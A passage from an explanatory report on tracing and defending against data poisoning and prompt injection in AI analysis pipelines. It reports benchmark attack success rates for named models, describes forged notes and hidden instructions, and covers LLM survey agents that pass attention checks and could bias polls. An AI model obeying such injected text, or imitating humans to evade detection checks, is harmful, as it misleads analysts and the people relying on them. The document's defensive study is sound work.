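| Remove one passage at a time | 13–18% | 24–34% |
| Ask the model to cite its sources | 16–22% | 62–74% |
| Give the model one passage at a time | 77–83% | 76–87% |
| Shapley values from a few random orders | 55–63% | 72–82% |
| TracLLM | 77–84% | 79–89% |

To save time, TracLLM divides the passages into groups and scores each group. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits each in half and repeats the process until each group contains a single passage. It still took six to eleven minutes per answer on the long documents, using a server with four powerful graphics processors.

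Giving the model one passage at a time did almost as well because each planted passage was usually enough by itself. When the model had to combine two planted passages to reach the false answer, this method found 14% to 36% of them, compared with 91% to 95% for TracLLM.

A model's own citations are convenient but easy to manipulate. GPT-4o cited 78% to 88% of the false texts behind its answers, but only 37% to 55% after the researchers added a request not to cite them.

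For the warehouse fire, the analyst should therefore remove documents in groups as well as one at a time, for example all posts with similar wording or all posts from one site. Repeating the ranking after each removal also helps. If the thirty posts about wiring pushed out the interview with the petrol witness, removing them before the ranking step brings the interview back, while removing them afterwards only shortens the list.

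### Tools for tracing a wrong answer

Researchers first built tracing tools for poisoned training data. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) started from a known misclassification and repeatedly clustered the training examples, discarding the benign ones until a suspicious set remained. They report that over 98.4% of the examples they identified were poisoned and that they found over 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The method requires the training data and access to the model's internals, and an analyst who rents a commercial model has neither.

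Later work extended the idea to models that several parties train together without pooling their data. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) traces a wrong answer to the participants who poisoned the model.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a tool for checking retrieved documents. It starts with a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported. It retrieves the top five texts for the question and asks a language model whether each one encourages that answer, regardless of whether the answer is true. It removes the texts that do, retrieves again and stops when it has five harmless texts.

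Across three attacks and three collections, RAGForensics classified 97.4% to 99.6% of the texts correctly. It wrongly flagged at most 2.7% of the harmless texts and missed at most 3.2% of the planted ones. When the researchers disguised the planted texts by adding the correct answer or a claim to support it, these error rates rose only to at most 4.3% and 4.7%. The tool is designed for cases where its owner can read the whole collection, someone has noticed the wrong answer, and the attacker wanted one particular answer. It can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors.

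The low false-alarm rate may not hold outside the main test, where the researchers had planted false texts for every question. The software looks for texts that support the wrong answer, and nearly all such texts in that test were planted. In the warehouse case, it would flag the newspaper's honest first report along with the thirty posts.

The researchers also suggest asking the question again after removing the traced texts. If the wrong answer remains, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is too strong for an analyst, because the answer would also remain if someone had poisoned the model itself, or if the search had missed one planted text that was enough to produce it. If the answer changes, an honest but mistaken source could still be responsible.

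TracLLM has similar limits. Its developers prove that, with exact Shapley values, it finds every text that caused the answer if any one of them is enough to produce it, or if all of them are required. The proof doesn't cover cases in between, such as when any five of thirty posts would be enough. TracLLM also returns a fixed number of passages. When the researchers planted one false text and asked for five passages, it found the planted text 92% of the time, but about four in five of the passages it returned had not been planted, so an analyst who blamed the source of every returned passage would usually be wrong.

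Correctly tracing a wrong output to its source can still lead to someone who meant no harm. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's AI Overviews recommended adding glue to pizza sauce because the model had received a Reddit user's joke. Tracing can find the joke, but nobody had planted it to deceive a model.

### Known-answer items and what a pass proves

Known-answer items are most useful in pairs that differ in one detail. To test for a trigger, the analyst can take twenty alerts about real attacks and change only the user's name. If the model dismisses eighteen of them when the user is named Alice and two when the user has another name, the name affects the labels. Poisoned data would explain this, but so might ordinary training text in which the name usually appears in harmless contexts.

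Test items must also resemble the real work. Palmieri and colleagues compare two tests of models in security analysis. In the first, which was multiple-choice, GPT-4o scored 91% and human experts averaged 72%. In the second, which followed an analyst's workflow from sorting reports to drafting an assessment, no model produced acceptable work on complex descriptions of attackers.

Correct labels on fifty clean items don't rule out steering, because a forged note can still change the label of the fifty-first.

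Survey researchers have a similar problem with attention checks, which are known-answer items for people, such as an instruction to select a particular option. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch inattention and misunderstanding, not opponents who adapt. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built a program on OpenAI's o4-mini that answers surveys as an invented person. It keeps its answers consistent with that person's age, income and education, and imitates human reading times, mouse movements and typing errors.

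The program passed all but ten of 6,000 attention-check trials (99.8%). It also declined 97.7% of the tasks that few humans could do, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly. Passing these checks shows that a respondent can follow instructions, which a language model can also do.

Fake respondents that pass the checks can also be biased on purpose. With no special instruction, the program named China as America's main military rival 86.3% of the time. Adding one sentence that told it not to portray China negatively reduced this to 11.7%. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 biased responses could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls near the end of the 2024 US presidential campaign. The polls averaged 1,599 respondents. The race was very close, so the same number of fake responses would matter less in most surveys.

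A test for AI responses is more informative when researchers know how often real people fail it. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* by giving twelve tests to 211 people in person. People failed some tests more than 16% of the time, and researchers could otherwise have mistaken those failures for AI. The five best tests together flagged 2.4% of these people and all the autonomous AI agents whose designers didn't know the tests.

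Some of these tests used transparent text that only an AI agent would read, so a test is another innocent explanation for hidden instructions in a file.

The same five tests flagged between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven online platforms. Four of them never flagged an agent whose designer knew the tests, and the agent didn't attempt the fifth. The agent cost $6.23 per survey and respondents received $1, so the researchers consider it useless for earning money, but someone who wants to change a result doesn't need to make a profit. At that price, 52 responses would cost about $324, not counting the work of building the agent and getting it into the sample.

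Researchers dispute how often this happens. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but around 16% from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The survey company Prolific funded the study, and Westwood objects that outsiders can't test its detector. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), one of whom works for Prolific, argue that Westwood's papers overstate the case and confuse different risks. The dispute doesn't affect the narrower result that passing an attention check doesn't establish who or what gave the answer.

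### Auditing two groups

In the comparison of threatening posts from two halves of a city, 100 planted labels raised the false-positive rate in the east. The model wrongly marked 325 of 4,500 harmless eastern posts as threatening (about 7.2%), compared with 225 of 4,500 western ones (5%). Human checkers could expose the difference, but they would have to read many posts.

For an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of harmless posts they need from each district is about

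$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times (0.0670 + 0.0475)}{0.0222^2} \approx 1{,}800$$

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two false-positive rates, 1.96 corresponds to the significance level, and 0.84 corresponds to the 80% chance of detection. Since a tenth of the posts really are threatening, the checkers would have to read about 2,000 from each district, or 40% of the collection.

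A small spot check is much less useful. If a share *s* of the items is planted, a random sample of *n* items contains none of them with a probability of roughly

$$(1 - s)^n$$

If 1% of items are planted, the chance that a random sample of 100 contains none of them is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes a sample of about 300. Even then, the checkers may not recognise a planted error. In this example, a sample of 100 posts contains an average of six or seven wrong labels, only one of which is planted.

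Reading only the posts that the model marked as threatening, 775 in the east and 675 in the west, takes less work and still finds every false positive in the collection. A gap between 325 false positives in the east and 225 in the west is far larger than chance would normally produce. The checkers shouldn't know which district a post comes from, or they may judge one district's posts more strictly.

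This shortcut can't detect an attack that hides threats. In the earlier example, an attacker needed the model to miss only 17 threatening posts to conceal a real difference. Those 17 would be among more than 4,200 unmarked eastern posts, along with about 60 threats the model had missed anyway.

An unequal error rate also has innocent explanations, so the analyst has to look at what the false positives have in common. If they share a slang word, the model probably misreads it. If 100 of them contain the same forged moderator's note, crafted text is a much better explanation. If someone invented the threatening posts themselves, the audit won't detect it, because the labels match the texts.

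### Checking provenance and timing

A timeline can show whether the thirty posts could have copied the newspaper. Any that appeared before its story can't have, although they and the newspaper may have used the same earlier source. The analyst should first check that the timestamps are comparable, because one site may display local time and another universal time, which can reverse the order of two posts an hour apart. Website owners can also change the dates they display, so records from a web archive or the analyst's own collector are more reliable.

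*Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* lists email addresses built to the same pattern, similar network addresses and very fast replies to a recruitment advert as reasons to suspect an account. Each sign can be innocent, but several together are harder to explain innocently. For example, students in one building may share a network address, and a popular mailing list can produce fifty replies in an hour.

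An analyst can still mistake the cause of a strong pattern. In *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, published by the Association for Psychological Science, the researcher Litman describes survey responses that seemed to come from bots but came from people in other countries who spoke little English and wanted to earn money. Their responses were fraudulent, but they had no interest in changing the results.

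Dekens recommends asking who created a source, why it exists, when it appeared and who benefits. The last question is the weakest, because almost any account of the fire helps somebody. For example, blaming the wiring helps the arsonist, but it may also help a rival electrician.

### What the data can show about intent

These tests examine documents, models and outputs, but intent depends on what a person knew and wanted. In the warehouse case, thirty people might honestly repeat a rumour about the wiring, or the arsonist's friends might write exactly the same posts from the same kinds of accounts at the same times. Every test would give the same result either way, so no result can make deception more or less likely.

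Real cases are rarely so evenly matched, and people often reasonably infer intent from conduct. A hidden paragraph that names the warehouse and contains an instruction for the model to leave out petrol is very unlikely to be an accident, and is good evidence that somebody wanted to influence a model's account of the fire. It doesn't identify the writer, who may not be the document's author, or show that the writer had this analyst in mind.

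Ordinary posts provide much weaker evidence. If removing them makes the electrical theory disappear from the summary, the conclusion depends on those posts, but this doesn't show what their authors wanted. A consistent bias doesn't prove intent either. Westwood found that his program could guess what a researcher hoped to find and produce answers that confirmed it. Someone who ran such a program only to collect survey payments could push the results in one direction without caring what they were.

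Evidence from outside the pipeline can fill some of these gaps. Registration or payment records might show that one person controlled all thirty accounts, which would establish coordination but not dishonesty, since an honest campaigner might also run several accounts. Messages in which the friends agree to blame the wiring would show a plan. If they tested earlier drafts on a model until its summary no longer mentioned the petrol, those drafts would show that they wanted it left out. The most important evidence would show that they already knew the fire was arson, because that would distinguish a lie from a mistake.

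An analyst usually can't obtain private messages or account records, though a court or the police sometimes can. Without those records, the analyst can still report that the electrical theory rests on thirty posts of unknown origin and that the other documents point to arson.

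## Safeguards and what they have been measured to do

A team can protect each stage of its pipeline, but no single safeguard covers every attack. For example, signing a training set doesn't protect against instructions hidden in a PDF, and removing hidden text still leaves any false statements in the visible text.

| Safeguard | What it stops or exposes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
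| Vet sources before collecting from them | Planted documents on new or anonymous sites | Crafted text in comments and uploads on trusted sites, and in log fields | Genuine witnesses who post anonymously |
| Remove or flag text that people can't see | Instructions in white, tiny or off-screen type | Crafted text in plain view, planted documents, poisoned models | Image descriptions and other harmless hidden text |
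| Mark outside text as untrusted data | Many commands and some forged notes | False claims that contain no instruction | Little, though its effect on ordinary accuracy is mostly unmeasured |
| Restrict the output | Inserted links, invented text, changes of format | A wrong choice among the allowed answers | Doubt and detail |
| Require a quotation from the original for each claim | Verdicts that no document supports | Omissions, and lies quoted accurately from planted documents | Time to check the quotations |
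| Sample discarded items | Relevant documents that the ranking dropped | Rare documents, and any the collector never found | Reading time |
| Sign and version training data | Changes made after signing | Poison already present at signing | Record keeping |

A publisher signs a training set by calculating a hash of the files and encoding it with a secret key. Anyone can then check that the files are the ones the publisher signed. This check would reveal whether an attacker had bought a domain listed in the training set and replaced its pages. Keeping old versions of a labeller lets a team go back to an earlier one if the latest was trained on planted labels.

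How to sample the discarded documents depends on what the analyst is worried about. In the warehouse case, the ranking drops 9,200 texts, and a random sample of 100 has a 1% chance of including the petrol witness's interview. But thirty planted posts push that interview down by only thirty places, so an analyst who reads the documents ranked 501 to 530 will find it. Random sampling works better for large losses. If 5% of the discarded texts are relevant articles in a language the ranker handles badly, a sample of 100 will almost certainly contain at least one.

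### Looking for hidden text instead of bad intentions

Software can find hidden text more easily than it can judge whether a sentence is an attack. ReversingLabs reports that in the email demonstration mentioned earlier, the summariser received 1,009 characters, of which the recipient could see only 537. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs an AI security project at the software-security organisation OWASP, recommends checking for such gaps before the text reaches a model. Such a filter doesn't need to recognise the wording, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

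Filters that look for suspicious wording are weaker. David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can rephrase a command in endless ways.

Even a good filter can raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose ten of the 10,000 files in the warehouse collection contain hidden instructions, and a filter catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless files. The analyst gets about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false. If the pipeline deletes every flagged file, it deletes about 100 harmless files along with the nine bad ones.

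Deleting whole documents also gives outsiders a way to hide evidence. Someone could get a newspaper article thrown out by posting a comment below it that looks like an attack. It's safer to remove only the suspicious passage, keep a copy of the original document and tell the analyst about the removal.

Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of Qwen3-4B as an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools such as email. The agent completed about 62% of its tasks when nobody attacked it, but only 16% under one attack when the detector PromptGuard discarded every email or document it flagged. PromptGuard blocked the attack well, but it also removed data the agent needed.

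### What marking text as untrusted adds

Akdemir and Levy's tests on CVs show which parts of this safeguard matter. Each row below covers 50 tests, and the CV reached the model in the same way in every row.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| Tags around the CV | 48% |
| Tags, and an instruction to treat tagged text only as information | 30% |
| Tags, and a warning in the main instructions that the applicant is trying to manipulate the rating | 22% |
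| The same tags and warning, with the warning immediately before and after the CV | 12% |

Tags alone stopped three more attacks out of 50 than no protection, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the improvement came from telling the model what the tags meant and putting a strong warning next to the CV. When the researchers also put the CV in a user message, the attack success rate fell to the 4% reported earlier.

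All these tests restricted the model's output to ratings from 0 to 4, but more than half of the attacks still succeeded when there was no other protection. The restriction doesn't stop an applicant from getting a higher rating, because the higher rating is also an allowed output. In the security-log tests, many labels and summaries also remained vulnerable to forged notes when the output was restricted.

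The 4% is probably too low for a determined attacker, because nobody rewrote the ten texts to get past the warnings. The log tests suggest that marking protects labels better than it protects summaries.

### How often current models follow injected instructions

The attack success rates that developers now publish for their models mostly concern agents that take harmful actions. Anthropic's July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5 uses a benchmark built with the security company Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes and other developers. An attack succeeds only if the model does something harmful and irreversible, such as leaking private data, deleting files or moving money, so making it leave petrol out of a summary wouldn't count.

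The benchmark draws on public competitions in which people attacked AI agents. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes one with 464 participants, 13 models and more than 272,000 attacks. No model resisted them all. For the current benchmark, the organisers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models. These attacks are fixed, so the attacker can't adapt to the model being tested.

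The 2.0% success rate given earlier for Opus 5 comes from this benchmark, which allows fifteen attempts. The rate for Opus 4.8, the previous model, was 5.5%. Rates for rival models ranged from 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark to 43.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models. Anthropic ran these comparisons itself, which is a reason for caution. However, it tested its own models without extra safeguards, while its rivals' public versions may have had some.

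Gray Swan later published its own results. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports attack success rates, within fifteen attempts, of 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with Anthropic's models close behind Google's. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. Gray Swan says it pays for these tests itself and controls the findings. It also sells testing tools and works with developers, including Nvidia, but Nvidia's poor result makes favouritism towards Nvidia unlikely. Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* private so that developers can't train on them.

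The choice of model therefore matters a great deal, especially for teams that run open models, such as Nemotron and Kimi, on their own machines to keep sensitive material private.

### When the attacker can adapt

Tests with fixed attacks can make a model look safer than it is. Nasr and colleagues (2025), whom Anthropic cites, found that adaptive attackers defeat many published defences. Anthropic therefore also reports tests in which attackers improved their texts over repeated attempts. Each cell below gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded. The models used extended reasoning before answering.

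| Setting | Attempts per scenario | Opus 4.8, no extra safeguards | Opus 5, no extra safeguards | Opus 5, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 200 | 7.03%, 23 of 40 | 0.56%, 13 of 40 | 0.18%, 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 7.14%, 7 of 14 | 0.54%, 1 of 14 | 0.25%, 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 10 | 31.5%, 81 of 129 | 3.70%, 11 of 129 | 0%, 0 of 129 |

An attacker who tries many times can still succeed when the success rate per attempt is low. The 0.56% rate in coding amounts to only about 45 successes in 8,000 attempts, but those occurred in 13 of the 40 scenarios. Someone who publishes hundreds of crafted posts also gets many attempts, though a real attacker usually can't see the results and may be noticed.

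The attackers also differed in how far they could adapt. In the coding test, Gray Swan's automated attacker had practised on the same scenarios but against earlier models, so it hadn't adapted to Opus 5. In the screen test, the attacker practised directly on the test cases. Anthropic describes these conditions as generous to the attacker, since outsiders rarely know exactly what system they are attacking.

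The browser test's result of zero successful attempts may not apply to a summariser. That test combined two safeguards, a program that flags suspicious incoming text and another that blocks dangerous actions. A misleading summary involves no dangerous action, so only the first could help. Anthropic measured the first without the second in the coding test, where it cut successful attempts by about two-thirds.

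Attack success rates can also vary widely for a single model. Without safeguards, Claude Mythos 5 followed an attacker's instructions in 0.45% of attempts in coding and 29.7% in the browser. An analyst who saw only the coding figure would greatly underestimate the risk of letting the model read web pages.

Older figures are also a poor guide. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time on one attempt and 63% within 100 attempts, on a benchmark that Anthropic has since retired because newer models scored too well. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026, attacks through the screen succeeded against Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of cases within 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, so this was probably an earlier round of the screen test in which Opus 5 failed in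 one scenario.

But the same February report gave Opus 4.6 a rate of 0% in coding, while the newer Opus 4.8 followed instructions in 7% of attempts in July's coding test. The most likely explanation is that the attacker had improved, so a 0% rate can become outdated even if the model doesn't change.

OpenAI has published less detail. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, the April 2026 report on GPT-5.5 covered one setting and used attacks that OpenAI already knew. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models scored near the maximum on the common tests, and introduced an automated attacker that OpenAI trains to find new weaknesses before release.

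Training on more attacks doesn't always make a model safer. Help Net Security describes an experiment in which researchers collected successful attacks with two automated tools and retrained a small model on each collection. New attacks succeeded in up to 19 of 40 tasks against the model trained on 7,132 attacks, and in up to 11 against the one trained on 4,282. The larger collection seems to have consisted mostly of rewordings of a few tricks. With only 40 tasks, the exact gap is uncertain, but three of the four setups showed the same pattern. A developer's claim to have tested a model against thousands of attacks is weak evidence of safety unless the attacks were different from each other.

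The same researchers built a defence that rewards variety in the attacks and trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded in under 0.5% of attempts on average. Attackers who kept rewriting their texts for about 250 attempts still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard tasks. The retrained agent completed slightly more ordinary tasks than before.

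### Five scores, one of them corrupted

A team that doesn't trust one model can ask several and combine their answers. Suppose five models each score, from 0 to 100, how strongly a set of documents suggests arson, and an attacker lowers some of the scores to 0.

| Scores | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 78, 80, 81, 83, 85 | 81.4 | 81 |
| 78, 80, 81, 83, **0** | 64.4 | 80 |
| 78, 80, 81, **0**, **0** | 47.8 | 78 |
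| 78, 80, **0**, **0**, **0** | 31.6 | 0 |

The median, the middle value when the scores are in order, hardly moves until the attacker controls three of the five. Statisticians measure this resistance with the *breakdown point*, the smallest share of the values that someone has to corrupt to push the result as far as they like. For *n* values it is

$$\varepsilon_{mean} = \frac{1}{n}, \qquad \varepsilon_{median} = \frac{\lfloor (n+1)/2 \rfloor}{n}$$

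where the half-brackets mean rounding down. With five values, that is 20% for the mean and 60% for the median. As the number of values grows, the mean's breakdown point approaches zero and the median's approaches 50%. The definition assumes that a corrupted value can be any number. On a scale from 0 to 100, one bad score in five can move the mean by at most 20 points, which is still enough to change many conclusions.

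For labels, the equivalent of the median is a majority vote. If crafted text fools each of five models 20% of the time and their failures are independent, it fools at least three of them on

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{5-k} \approx 5.8\%$$

of documents. All five would agree on the false label only about once in 3,000 documents, so their agreement would be strong evidence that nobody had fooled them.

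If all five have the same weakness, however, the text fools either all of them or none. The majority is then wrong 20% of the time, no better than a single model, and every wrong answer is unanimous. In Yao and colleagues' tests, the forged notes claiming certainty came close to this extreme. Models from different companies may have learned from much of the same text, so using several brands doesn't make their errors independent.

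The breakdown point is measured in corrupted scores rather than attacks, and one crafted document can corrupt all five scores if all five models read it. Having one model assess each document separately and then taking the median of those assessments helps more, because each crafted document can then corrupt only its own assessment. Thirty planted posts among the eighty documents would be a minority, but they could become a majority if the ranking step has already excluded other documents. The analyst should therefore also count repeated claims from the same source as one.

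### People who check the output

Human review is the usual last safeguard, but people often accept a machine's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen et al., 2023), 27 radiologists assessed breast scans with suggestions from a supposed AI system. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
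|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of doctors got fewer than half of the scans right when given a wrong suggestion. The doctors could see the complete scan, whereas an analyst reading a one-page summary can't see the underlying evidence. However, analysts who expect manipulation might be more careful than doctors using a medical tool.

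In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), people judged defendants in simulated criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system. Incorrect advice reduced their accuracy, particularly when they received it before making their own judgement. An analyst could therefore read a few documents and write down a provisional view before opening the AI summary.

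A reviewer who sees only the summary can't notice an omission, and neither can a second reviewer. Opening the cited documents rarely helps, because they probably don't mention the petrol either.

Choosing the documents at random is much better. Eleven of the eighty documents mention petrol, so the chance that five random ones include at least one of the eleven is

$$1 - \frac{69}{80}\times\frac{68}{79}\times\frac{67}{78}\times\frac{66}{77}\times\frac{65}{76} \approx 53\%$$

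With ten documents it is 79%. The analyst has to read the originals, because a hidden instruction that removed the mention of petrol from the summary could also remove it from a model's shorter notes on each document. If only one document mentions petrol, a random sample of ten will include that document only one time in eight.

### Official advice

Official guidance mostly advises organisations to plan for attacks that get past their defences. In its 2025 guide to attacks on machine learning, NIST notes that current defences don't fully protect against hidden instructions. It suggests that designers assume such attacks are possible whenever a model processes untrusted material, and limit what the model can access. For training data collected from the web, it recommends that publishers provide hashes and that users check the data against them.

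In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published *AI Data Security* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from the UK, Australia and New Zealand. It focuses on the data itself, and recommends using reliable sources, tracking provenance, checking hashes, signing trusted revisions and controlling who can change the data. These measures are good protection for a team's own training set, but they are harder to follow in open-source intelligence, where the most useful source may be an anonymous account.

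David C's December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argues that nobody may ever fully prevent prompt injection. He recommends using ordinary software to limit the system's actions regardless of what the model writes, and suggests not using a language model if the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also advises buyers to distrust products that claim to stop prompt injection, and advises organisations to log enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output.

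He endorses a rule that a model processing a stranger's text should have no more privileges than the stranger. The rule was meant for systems that can send emails or change files, but analysts can apply a version of it to conclusions, since a summary of anonymous posts deserves no more trust than the posts, however professional it sounds.

### How much checking costs

In the warehouse case, suppose the analyst reads 240 words a minute and the documents average 600 words. Reading ten random originals takes 25 minutes, and reading the thirty documents just below the cut-off takes another 75. Checking about 100 false alarms at a minute each adds 100 minutes. The total is 200 minutes, enough time to read all eighty documents behind the summary.

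For a single important question, the analyst may therefore be better off reading the eighty documents and using the summary only as an index. The safeguards take less work per question when a team asks many questions of the same collection, because it has to investigate the false alarms only once.
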